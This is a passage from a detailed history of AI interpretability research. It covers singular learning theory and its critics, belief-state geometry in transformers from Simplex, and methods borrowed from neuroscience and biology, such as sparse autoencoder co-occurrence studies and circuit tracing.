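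The other matches are weaker evidence. A network changes in many ways throughout training, and a search with enough different measures will probably find a change in any period. However, similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, and more common measures of curvature did not show such clear boundaries in the regression model. The LLC is also useful because researchers can compute it without knowing in advance what structure to look for, though they still have to work out afterwards what has changed. The study does not establish that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, a question Hoogland and colleagues leave for future work.

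The LLC fell during the third stage in the language model, and fell steeply during the third and fourth stages in the regression model. In the usual SLT account, the LLC rises as learning moves from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss. Part of the regression model's fall may be due to the normalisation weights that went to zero, because the model's output then no longer depends on many other weights. The theory allows such a fall, since a lower LLC at the same loss would lower the free energy. But it did not predict when one would occur, and the researchers call a full explanation an open problem.

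George Wang and colleagues next measured parts of the network separately. To get a coefficient for one attention head, they froze all the other weights and sampled only that head's. They could also change the data on which they measured the loss. Hoogland, who took part, described the results to Daniel Filan in episode 38.2 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in autumn 2024. In a two-layer language model, the coefficients of different kinds of head followed different curves during training, with induction heads in one group and heads that had memorised short phrases in another. When the researchers switched to data containing a lot of computer code, the induction heads' curves, which had looked alike, diverged. Further analysis showed that one of these heads specialised in punctuation and other syntax.

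The coefficients also led the researchers to a circuit that was new to them. At one point in training, the first layer seemed to lose information about memorised phrases while the second layer was still gaining it. The researchers investigated with standard interpretability methods and found heads in the two layers that together handled nested punctuation, such as a quotation that must end before the bracket around it closes. They confirmed that the heads worked together by ablation, which means disabling a component or connection and checking what goes wrong. Hoogland acknowledged that other techniques could probably sort the heads as well, and that the team still did not fully understand this small model.

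### What the theory explains

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the June 2023 meeting, thought SLT's significance was overstated. His essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) is mainly about generalisation, a trained network's ability to do well on new data. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images in a huge number of ways, most of which would fail on new images, yet training tends to find one that works. SLT enthusiasts had suggested that this happens because degenerate solutions dominate the posterior, degenerate solutions are simple, and simple solutions generalise.

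Skalse disputed the middle step. He imagined a learner that fits polynomials, in which the constant term is a single parameter but the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five. He argued that the redundancy among those five parameters makes x⁴ the most degenerate solution to a one-point dataset, even though simpler functions also pass through the point. This learner satisfies the assumptions of SLT but would generalise badly. Whether degenerate solutions are simple depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, and SLT makes no particular assumption about that. Skalse's own explanation for generalisation is that in neural networks far more parameter settings give simple functions than complicated ones. He thinks that anyone who assumes this no longer needs the mathematics of SLT to explain generalisation.

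Murfet was not sure that the coefficients in this example came out as Skalse said, but he agreed that such a model could exist. He separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, and he thought SLT came close to solving it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data that people care about, and he agreed that existing results were far from answering it. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better. Murfet also said he had met people at the Berkeley meeting who believed that SLT had solved the second puzzle, and he accepted that popular accounts of the theory had not done enough to prevent this misunderstanding.

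Other replies defended more of the original claim. One commenter objected that the polynomial learner has the same redundancies everywhere, while a neural network has extra ones only at certain weights, which tend to be where the function is simple. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks. It does not follow from SLT, however, so it still has to be established separately. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggested that Skalse's alternative is itself a study of singular models and that researchers could investigate how it relates to the learning coefficient.

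Skalse's other main objection was to SLT's reliance on the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why learners generalise. Murfet answered that researchers have to find out by experiment how much data is enough, and cited the toy model, where the formula worked with hundreds of data points. But that model has only 18 parameters, and the result may not extend to larger networks. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the approximation's errors at finite data may grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

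By the end of the exchange, Murfet no longer based his case for SLT on generalisation. He wrote that its value lay in understanding phase transitions and the emergence of structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there. In the 2024 interview with Filan, Hoogland of Timaeus still introduced SLT as a theory that answers some questions about why networks generalise as well as they do.

### The trouble with "phase transition"

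If phase transitions were now the main reason to study SLT, the meaning of the term mattered. Timaeus had announced that phase transitions organise learning, while acknowledging that the strongest objection it knew was that nobody had shown how common they were. A commenter on the announcement asked whether anyone had shown that they occurred in networks larger than toy models. Many researchers use the term for any sudden bend in a loss curve. In physics, a phase transition involves a jump between minima of an energy, but a loss curve can also bend suddenly because several parts of a network must all improve before any of them is useful, which need not involve such a jump.

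The reply distinguished Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior jumps at a certain number of data points, from dynamical ones, in which a training run moves from the influence of one flat point in the landscape to that of another. Only the Bayesian kind is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The reply conceded that nobody had yet established that Bayesian transitions exist in larger networks, but said it was reasonable to be confident that they do. The commenter asked people to say which kind they mean, especially when they cite each other's work.

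By February 2024, Timaeus had begun using the term "developmental stages" instead. It considered the stages in the small transformers consistent with Bayesian phase transitions, but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The new term is more accurate, but it also reflects a weaker claim, because a stage that lasts thousands of steps is much easier to find than a sudden jump. A developer who hopes to catch a dangerous capability as it forms would also have less of a signal to watch for.

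## 2024 to 2026: computational mechanics and the founding of Simplex

In 2024 the physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai founded a research organisation, Simplex, to apply computational mechanics to AI. The theory grew out of the study of chaos in physics, where even exact equations allow prediction only for a limited time. Their approach starts from the data, whereas singular learning theory describes how a network's weights settle during training. Riechers and Shai used computational mechanics to work out what a perfect predictor would have to keep track of while reading a sequence, and then looked for that information inside a trained transformer.

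### How the founders came to AI

Riechers learned computational mechanics at the University of California, Davis, from Jim Crutchfield, its leading figure, and later took his doctorate in Crutchfield's group. Shai read about the theory around 2016, during a decade in experimental neuroscience, but never found a use for it in that work. In September 2024 they told Filan, on his podcast AXRP, that ChatGPT had unsettled them both. Shai was training rats on simple tasks when he encountered it. He had assumed that intelligence depended on feedback loops and the complex branching of real neurons, and transformers seemed too simple to do what ChatGPT did.

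Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Timaeus's founders, knew Shai and wrote unexpectedly to Riechers, saying that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Both men at first told him that it would not apply, because the theory concerns systems that change over time and a transformer passes its input straight through its layers. They changed their minds after considering how the network's internal state varies from word to word in a text. Sarah Marzen, another specialist in the theory, joined them.

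According to Shai's (2024) forum post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a Lightspeed Grant paid for the first work. Shai continued it as a PIBBSS affiliate, and Riechers spent part of early 2024 at MATS. Simplex received seed funding just before the post appeared that April. By February 2025 the founders' papers listed Simplex at the Astera Institute in California, and *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), an interview published by Astera, calls Simplex an Astera grantee. In a review of his post about 600 days after it appeared, Shai wrote that Simplex had around ten staff.

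Both founders had known the theory for years, and Gietelink Oldenziel persuaded them to try it, so the idea did not come from a programme. But the programmes helped turn a side project into an organisation. Riechers, who was about to take a tenure-track job in Spain, says that MATS surrounded him with people who understood machine learning, which had not been his strength. Shai says that PIBBSS supported both their research and the founding of Simplex. He also thinks that Simplex's ability to raise money and attract staff depended heavily on the post, which he wrote while at PIBBSS. However, the Lightspeed Grant came first, and it is unclear whether the two would have got as far with only that money and each other's help.

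Simplex's founders, like Timaeus's, had a theory that suited their new subject, because computational mechanics is about predicting sequences, which is what language models learn to do.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. The conference paper that followed the post under the same title, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), mainly uses a machine with three states, whose tokens are the letters A, B and C. At each step the machine has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the others, and then it emits a letter. Here each state is named after the letter it emits most often. A machine that has just arrived in state A emits A 85 per cent of the time, and B and C 7.5 per cent of the time each.

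An observer who knows all this still does not know which state the machine is in, and can only assign a probability to each. This list of probabilities is the belief state, η. To update it, the observer needs a matrix for each letter. The matrix for A gives the probability that a machine in one state emits an A and ends up in another:

| From | To state A | To state B | To state C |
|---|---|---|---|
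| State A | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State B | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| State C | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

When token x appears, the observer multiplies the belief by the matrix for x and then rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is just the sum of the entries in the numerator.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of one third in each state and sees an A. Multiplying this belief by the matrix gives 0.2833, 0.025 and 0.025. Their sum, 0.3333, is the probability of seeing an A, and dividing by it gives a new belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would raise the first number to about 0.975. If the second letter were a B instead, the belief would be about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). B followed by A would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), so the belief depends on the order of the letters as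 well as how many of each there are.

Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point into a smaller, distorted triangle towards the A corner, and the other letters do the same towards their own corners. After one letter, the belief must lie in one of three smaller triangles. Applying the same three rules for the next letter gives nine even smaller triangles. Repeating this process produces a fractal, a pattern with similar structure at every scale.

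An observer of a machine with three states can thus have infinitely many possible beliefs about its current state, and predicting a source can take a much more complex machine than imitating it. Riechers told Filan that fractals generally appear when the current state and the next token do not together determine the next state. If they do determine it, the observer eventually has only as many possible beliefs as the machine has states.

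### Finding the fractal

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter from up to ten previous ones. They ran every possible sequence through it and recorded the final layer's activations, a. The update rule gave the correct belief, b, for each sequence. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to b. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, and the fractal appeared when they plotted the values of Wa + c in the triangle.

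The regression could not have produced the fractal by memorising the answers, because it had only 195 adjustable numbers and there are almost 90,000 sequences of up to ten letters. When the researchers fitted it to a random fifth of the data, it did about equally well on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was rough early in training and sharpened as predictions improved, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

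The theory specified the shape but not how the network would store it. Shai and Riechers told Filan that they had no good explanation for why a linear map was enough. At a hackathon that Simplex co-hosted in June 2024, Rick Goldstein showed that it need not be, by choosing a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted another process perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly.

However, the picture is not conclusive evidence that the network represents beliefs, because a network that represented only the next-letter probabilities would show the same fractal. In this process, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. The beliefs are therefore a stretched version of the next-letter probabilities, which any good predictor must compute.

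### Information beyond the next token

The theory makes the stronger claim that a good predictor keeps information it does not need yet. The paper's simplest example is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that a random bit comes next. One who sees 10 can't tell whether the process is about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. In both cases, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the bit after that is certain to be 0 after 01, and has only a one in four chance of being 0 after 10. An observer who treated the two cases as the same would predict the next bit just as well, but the following bit less well.

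A recurrent network carries a single state forward from token to token. A result that Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield published in 2001 implies that if such a network predicts the next token perfectly, its state must hold everything relevant to the whole future. Shai, Marzen and colleagues say this is much less obvious for transformers, and treat it as a hypothesis. They tested it on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit.

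No single layer represented these beliefs well, but the regression recovered them from the activations of all layers joined together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The theory can account for the final layer's poor representation, because nothing after that layer uses earlier tokens' activations, so the network can discard whatever the next prediction doesn't need.

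This result supports the theory better than the fractal does, and Shai later regretted leaving it out of the post. But it is technically weaker, because joining the layers gives the regression several times as many input variables, this process allows far fewer sequences, and the paper describes its held-out test and shuffle only for the three-letter process.

### How attention approximates an update

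Neither experiment shows how a transformer would arrive at the beliefs. The update rule works step by step because each belief depends on the one before, whereas attention processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up a weighted contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how single-layer transformers handle this mismatch in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Mateusz Piotrowski, who found the mechanism and ran most of the experiments, was at MATS with Shai as his mentor, so this paper is MATS's clearest contribution to the work.

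Attention computed an approximation, starting from the belief an observer would hold before seeing anything and adding, for each earlier token, the correction that token would justify on its own. The theory predicts how fast these corrections fade. If the machine moves to each of the other states with probability x, a token n steps back should count for (1 − 3x)ⁿ as much as a current one. With x at 0.15, the previous token counts for 0.55 and a token five steps back for about 0.05. The trained network's attention weights followed this curve and hardly depended on which tokens they applied to. The vectors that attention summed pointed towards the corners of the triangle.

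When x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative. The machine then changes state so often that an A makes state A less likely one step later, more likely two steps later, and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head can't produce this alternation. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. In networks with two heads, the heads had opposite effects and together produced the alternating pattern. Someone who knew only the data and the architecture could have predicted that the network would need two heads, and interpretability researchers can rarely make such predictions.

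After attention, the layer's multi-layer perceptron transforms the approximation into something close to the true beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues did not work out how it does this. Their formula fitted best when a state emitted its own letter between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, and less well outside that range. The original experiment used 85 per cent. They also studied only one family of processes, in which attention can largely ignore what the tokens are, which it cannot do in language.

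### One large belief or several small ones

In 2024, Shai and Riechers already acknowledged that the simplest form of the theory could not apply to large language models, because the smallest machine that could generate the text on the internet would have far more states than any residual stream has dimensions. Shai told Filan that this was a reason to be excited rather than scared, since it showed where to look for compression.

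Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, proposed one form the compression could take. Suppose the source consists of five parts with three states each. A belief about all 3⁵ = 243 combinations takes 242 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. They call this a joint representation. A network could instead use a factored representation, which keeps a separate belief about each part and takes two dimensions per part, or 10 in total. With ten parts, the joint representation would take 59,048 dimensions and the factored one 20. The factored representation loses no information if the parts are independent given the observed tokens. Otherwise it discards the correlations between them.

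The researchers ran five such processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the tokens indicated that they had parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations. The factored hypothesis had predicted 10 dimensions by this measure, and the joint hypothesis 135. The parts occupied subspaces at nearly right angles. A larger network with 480 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, gave similar results.

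The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the correct beliefs about the parts become correlated and the factored form becomes less accurate. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded only later, if at all. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, they stayed close to the factored form. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward dividing the world into parts.

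The dimension count rules out the joint representation in these networks, but the preference for separate parts may have a more mundane cause. A transformer's output layer uses logarithms of probabilities, and for independent parts the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum of one term per part. Twelve dimensions are enough to express every such sum here, so the output layer alone could lead a network to represent the parts separately. Networks also often learn a simple, less accurate solution first, as those in Timaeus's experiments did. The study cannot show whether transformers factor information about the more distant future, because in these processes each part's belief corresponds exactly to its next output.

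### From letters to language models

A regression can show that activations contain the beliefs in a simple form, but not that the network uses them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not tested whether it does. A direct test is to change the stored belief and see whether the predictions change to match.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Shai and Riechers, did this with six openly available language models of up to nine billion parameters. They prompted the language models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study and which the language models had almost certainly never seen. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. At that point, the main language model they report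 on typically predicted about as well as an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five letters.

Regressions recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Where beliefs contain more information than the next-letter probabilities, the activations did too, by roughly the amount the theory predicts. The researchers then overwrote the part of the activations that held the belief. The models predicted about as well as before when the replacement was an appropriate belief, and much worse when it was an unrelated one.

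This is the best evidence so far that models use something like a belief state. They may use only part of it, because changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities it implies, and those alone could explain an effect on the next prediction. The researchers had also chosen processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, yet on some of them the smallest model did no better than an observer who remembers a single letter. The most important limitation is that strings of the letters F, Q and V are not language. The study shows that a pretrained model can form these beliefs about a new source, but not whether it holds similar ones about the subject or tone of an ordinary text.

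*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It describes a model trained on readable text into which the researchers had inserted a hidden variable with eight states. Because they controlled the variable, they could calculate the correct beliefs about its state. A regression recovered a noisy version of these beliefs from the model's residual stream. The regression did poorly on a control model trained on ordinary text, where the same themes appeared only by chance.

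Matthew Levinson worked with entirely natural text in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), searching the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Simplex supported the work with a scholarship and computing time. Levinson found 13 candidate groups. A group could form a triangle merely because its features cover different situations, so he checked whether a position inside the triangle predicted the next word better than the group's best single feature did. Five groups passed, and none of three randomly assembled control groups did. But with only three controls, all of them would fail about 29 per cent of the time even if random groups were as likely to pass as the candidates.

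An AI judge could identify the corners of only one of the five groups reliably enough to test steering. In that test, Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and checked whether the text changed accordingly. The group's corners seemed to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. This group scored 0.419, the highest of all, but one of the random groups reached 0.358. Levinson calls his findings preliminary and says confirming them would require labelled test material that does not exist yet.

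The main obstacle is that nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can describe any source of tokens if it can have infinitely many states. The theory applies to language in principle, but it no longer predicts a specific shape to look for. A missing fractal would have counted against the theory in the three-letter experiment, but if a search of a language model finds no triangles, they may be absent, compressed or somewhere else. A positive result can also mislead. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the theory to interacting agents, cites earlier work in which models passed standard tests for a world model even though their internal states were incoherent.

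In his later review of the 2024 post, Shai calls the research programme a bet that could fail to be useful at scale. He says one team at Simplex looks for faults in the theory and its experiments, partly by separating information about the next token from information about the more distant future. Other staff are building tools to find belief geometry in language models without knowing its shape beforehand.

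Meanwhile, the small processes may be useful for checking other people's methods. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders usually can't tell whether the features they find are the right ones, and Shai proposed to Filan that networks with known beliefs could serve as a benchmark. Before turning to Gemma, Levinson tested his method on a transformer trained on a process with five known parts. The method found all five, but the beliefs it recovered matched the true ones with an average R² of only 0.61.

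## 2022 to 2026: what neuroscientists and biologists tried

Adam Shai came to Simplex from experimental neuroscience, but the theory he applied to language models came from physics. Other life scientists brought methods from their own fields to the fellowships and AI companies. Life scientists founded fewer dedicated organisations than physicists did, and the evidence only partly explains why.

Life and cognitive scientists outnumbered physicists in PIBBSS's first cohort, so a shortage of recruits was not the reason there. A likelier reason is that Timaeus and Simplex each formed around a theory that needed years of work by the same people, whereas a method of analysing recordings can spread without an organisation. Life scientists who were curious about artificial networks also had other places to go. Harvard's Kempner Institute studies natural and artificial intelligence together, and the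 Simons Foundation's NeuroAI & Geometric Data Analysis Lab analyses the geometry of representations and tests its ideas on neural data. AI companies hired others. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a computational neuroscientist by training, worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Jack Lindsey, who has a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience, became one of Anthropic's leading interpretability researchers. All this fits the pattern, but it does not show what potential founders were thinking.

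### Shapes, lesions and counts

Neuroscientists used to describe the brain mostly one cell at a time. Once they could record hundreds of cells together, many of them began to study the joint activity of populations of neurons. As *The shape of our thoughts* explains, the firing rates of N neurons at one moment are N numbers, which define a point in N-dimensional space. The point moves as the activity changes, and the points for many stimuli form a shape. Population geometry is the study of how many dimensions these shapes fill, which stimuli have points close together, and whether the points form a line, a ring or separate clumps.

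Representational similarity analysis, a common technique, measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ and puts these distances in a table. Researchers can then compare the tables of two brains, or of a brain and a network, without knowing which neurons correspond. The distances also stay roughly the same when researchers can observe only random mixtures of the neurons. This matters for brain scanners, which average over hundreds of thousands of cells at each point.

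Describing the geometry of neural activity does not establish that the animal uses that geometry. To test this, neuroscientists damage or silence part of the brain and see what the animal can no longer do, or stimulate it and see what the animal does. The equivalent methods in interpretability are ablation and steering.

Co-occurrence statistics are simpler. They compare how often two things appear together with how often they would by chance. Ecologists use them to study species that share a habitat, and the botanist Paul Jaccard devised a measure of co-occurrence while studying alpine plants.

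### Geometry and in-context learning

Nischal Mainali's 2023 PIBBSS project applied population geometry to large language models and their capabilities. In their retrospective, Ammann and Nesic quote an unnamed mentor who praised a fellow for turning a general enthusiasm about neuroscience and interpretability into several promising projects. They describe Mainali's work in only one sentence and give no results that an outsider could check.

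More is available on what he did next. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, simplified a transformer until they could solve the equations of its training. Mainali was by then at the Hebrew University's brain sciences centre, and Lucas Teixeira was at PIBBSS. Their model has one layer and one attention head, without the usual non-linear step. It must infer a linear rule from examples, as Timaeus's regression model did. The inputs vary in several independent directions, and for each direction the network learns a strength, a, which grows according to

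τ da/dt = 2a(1 − ca), with τ = 1/(ηPs²)

Here s is the variance of the inputs in that direction, η is the learning rate, P is the number of training tasks, and c is a constant that fixes the final strength at 1/c. The strength a grows exponentially while it is small, then levels off. Because τ depends on the square of the variance, the network learns a direction with twice the variance roughly four times as fast. Although each strength follows a smooth curve, the loss appears to fall in sudden steps, with a plateau while the next direction is still too weak to matter.

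Simulations matched these predictions closely. But Mainali and Teixeira chose tasks whose rules line up with the directions of the input data, and the rules of real tasks may not. They also looked for separate timescales in ordinary non-linear transformers, including one that learned modular arithmetic and began to generalise only long after it had fitted its training examples. Its loss curve resembled the one from the solved model. Many mechanisms can produce a curve with plateaus and drops, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

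Mainali and Teixeira used exactly solvable models, an approach that began with deep linear networks, instead of a method for studying brain recordings. They derived a conservation law from a symmetry, as a physicist would. The symmetry is the same redundancy that makes the network y = abx singular.

Jan Bauer took two degrees in physics at Aachen before starting a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience, according to his CV. In the summer of 2024 he worked on the geometry of in-context learning at PIBBSS, with Kirchner as his adviser. PIBBSS says he concentrated on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The project ended with a recorded talk. PIBBSS links no paper, and Bauer's CV from January 2025 lists none on the subject, so it is hard to say what the neuroscience contributed.

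### Do features occur independently?

Matthew Clarke came from cancer research, a field further from AI interpretability. He had used computational network models to look for better drug combinations against breast cancer, and then worked at University College London on predicting which tumours would resist radiotherapy. He joined PIBBSS for the summer of 2024. That December, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom published *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, the best-documented project by a life scientist in these programmes.

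Researchers usually label the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary one at a time, by reading the texts that activate each entry most strongly. This is reliable only if an entry means the same thing regardless of which others are active. Clarke and his co-authors call the entries latents and keep the word "feature" for whatever the language model represents, since the two may not match. They wanted to know how often latents are active on the same token (a word or part of a word).

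They used two openly available language models, GPT2-Small and the newer and larger Gemma-2-2b. For GPT2-Small they had a series of autoencoders trained on the same layer, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 49,152 latents, and sampled about two million tokens. The chance that two independent latents are both active on a token is the product of their separate chances. Two independent latents that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens should therefore both be active on about 200 of the two million.

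The actual counts were spread much more widely than this. Many pairs coincided far less often than they would by chance, and some far more often. PIBBSS calls the pattern heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are more common than expected, and says it challenges basic assumptions about autoencoders. Clarke and colleagues conclude more cautiously that most latents are independent and a small fraction form clusters.

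To find the clusters, they scored each pair of latents by Jaccard's measure, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If one latent is active on 100 tokens, another on 50, and both on 30, the score is 30/120, or 0.25. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up alone. They are "independent" in a looser sense than the statistical one, because a latent without a strong partner can still be active alongside others less often than chance predicts. The number left alone also depends on the cut-off.

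One cluster of eight latents in GPT2-Small shows how labelling latents separately can go wrong. Seven of them each respond to one day of the week. The eighth is active together with any of the seven when the name of the day has no space before it, but a researcher who examined it alone, by reading the texts that activate it most, would label it as another detector for Tuesday.

Another cluster, in Gemma-2-2b, responds to expressions of quantity. One latent is active for "some of", another for "all of", and both for "most of". When the "some" latent is stronger, the text tends to express a smaller quantity, such as "many of". When the "all" latent is stronger, it tends to express a larger one, such as "almost all of". In this cluster, the separate labels predict what the combination means. In a third kind of cluster, the latents stand for different uses of a word such as "how", and several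 are active when the text is ambiguous between them. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such overlaps could be used to measure a model's uncertainty.

The rate of co-occurrence and the size of the clusters both fell as the dictionaries grew. A small dictionary may have room only for "red" and "circle" and have to combine them, while a larger one can include "red circle" as a single entry. The clusters may therefore reflect the size of the dictionary more than anything in the language model. Clarke, in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, describes them as probably a phenomenon of small autoencoders. But a larger dictionary doesn't remove ambiguity, so some overlap may remain at any size.

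The study supports only the modest conclusion that researchers should check which latents accompany the one they are labelling. The team found its examples by searching clusters for ones that made sense, so the examples do not show how common such cases are. The team also did not change the latents to test whether the language model uses these combinations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) later took whole sets of active latents as the unit of analysis. On synthetic inputs, the sets combined simply, as one would hope. In ordinary text, however, changes in the set did not match the changes in meaning that people see, which suggests that the problem is not limited to a few odd clusters.

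Jaccard's measure has long been a standard tool in computing, so a computer scientist could have run the same study. The study is better evidence for recruiting a careful scientist from biology than for importing a biological method. Clarke stayed in the field. In 2025 he was a lead author on *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues), which compared seven ways to stop a model from learning unwanted behaviour along with wanted skills. That project was about training, not what happens inside the model.

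### The NeuroAI roadmap

In November 2024 a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers assessed systematically what their field could offer. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, evaluate eight approaches over some hundred pages. Most of them, such as simulating brains or training AI systems on brain data, are attempts to build safer systems. The one that concerns interpretability pairs the tools of the two fields, and some of the pairs are these:

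| What researchers want to know | In neuroscience | In interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What does a unit respond to? | Tuning curves, from responses to stimuli that vary step by step | The same, with artificial neurons |
| Does behaviour depend on it? | Electrical stimulation, or switching cells on and off with light | Ablation, steering, and patching activations from one run into another |
| What information does the activity contain? | Decoding stimuli from recordings | Classifiers trained on activations |
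| Can a few elements describe the activity? | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders |
| Do two systems represent things alike? | Representational similarity analysis | Centred kernel alignment, a related measure |

The table can be read as a case for hiring neuroscientists, but it also shows how much interpretability researchers already had. Mineault and colleagues concede that interpretability may have already absorbed many of neuroscience's insights. They add that much of the neuroscience toolkit exists to cope with noisy and partial recordings. Some of neuroscience's most powerful methods treat the brain as a dynamical system whose state feeds back into itself, and a transformer has no obvious equivalent.

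They advised trying methods that interpretability had neglected, such as dynamical systems analysis and techniques from connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which. They also proposed studying newer recurrent models, which suit these tools better, and building networks that are modular and sparse from the start. They thought using ideas from AI interpretability in neuroscience was underexplored and likely to be useful. They wanted coordinated organisations to build recording devices and virtual animals, but left better interpretability tools to ordinary academic research, so even these advocates saw no need for a neuroscience equivalent of Timaeus.

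Since then, more visible work has followed from population geometry than from connectomics. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), who work in departments of neuroscience and psychology, took up the subject of Bauer's project in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that in the late layers they studied, the angle between two activation vectors indicates how similar the model's predictions are, while a vector's length carries contextual information that does not determine the prediction. They used this structure to selectively change which token the model predicted. This intervention established that the angles matter, which a description of the geometry alone would not have done.

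A 2026 forum post, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, describes a "geometric turn" in mechanistic interpretability, from single directions to curved surfaces of activations. The roadmap probably deserves little credit for this shift, because Mineault and colleagues had themselves reported that the field was moving from single neurons to populations, as neuroscience had done in the 2010s.

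### Biology as a model for the laboratories

AI companies have also borrowed ideas from the life sciences. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. It compares training to evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms, and interpretability researchers to the biologists who must work those mechanisms out.

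In circuit tracing, which is not a biological technique, Lindsey and colleagues replaced dense parts of the network with sparse ones that are easier to interpret, then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. In one case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, so it seemed to have picked the rhyme in advance. The researchers tested this as a neuroscientist would. When they suppressed the feature, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted one for "green", the line ended in "green". The experiment would be as convincing without the comparison to biology, but the comparison adds a willingness to study one case at a time without expecting a general law. The researchers found their graphs of how features influenced each other satisfying for only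 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Some terms borrowed from neuroscience imply more than the research has shown. IAIFI, an MIT-based institute for AI and physics, highlights research that found "brain-like functional lobes" among the features of a language model. Neuroscientists assign a function to a brain region partly because damage to it impairs particular abilities. IAIFI lists as an open question whether anyone can manipulate or interpret the model's lobes as separate modules. Until someone has tested this, "lobe" means only that related features lie near each other.

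The most ambitious idea borrowed from neuroscience is the global workspace. In this theory of consciousness, many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a central workspace makes it available to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported something functionally similar in Anthropic's model Claude in their paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

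Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each input would change each output of a system. The lens averages these effects over many contexts to identify the concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize", according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). The team calls this set of representations the J-space. The model can use a single J-space concept, such as "France", to get to the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

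The theory supplied predictions that could have failed, not only vocabulary. The researchers tested five properties of a workspace, including that the model can report, control and reason with the workspace's contents. Reportability is the least surprising, since the lens is designed to find what the model is disposed to say. The blocking experiment is stronger evidence because it found that reasoning depends on the J-space while fluent conversation does not, a result the lens does not guarantee.

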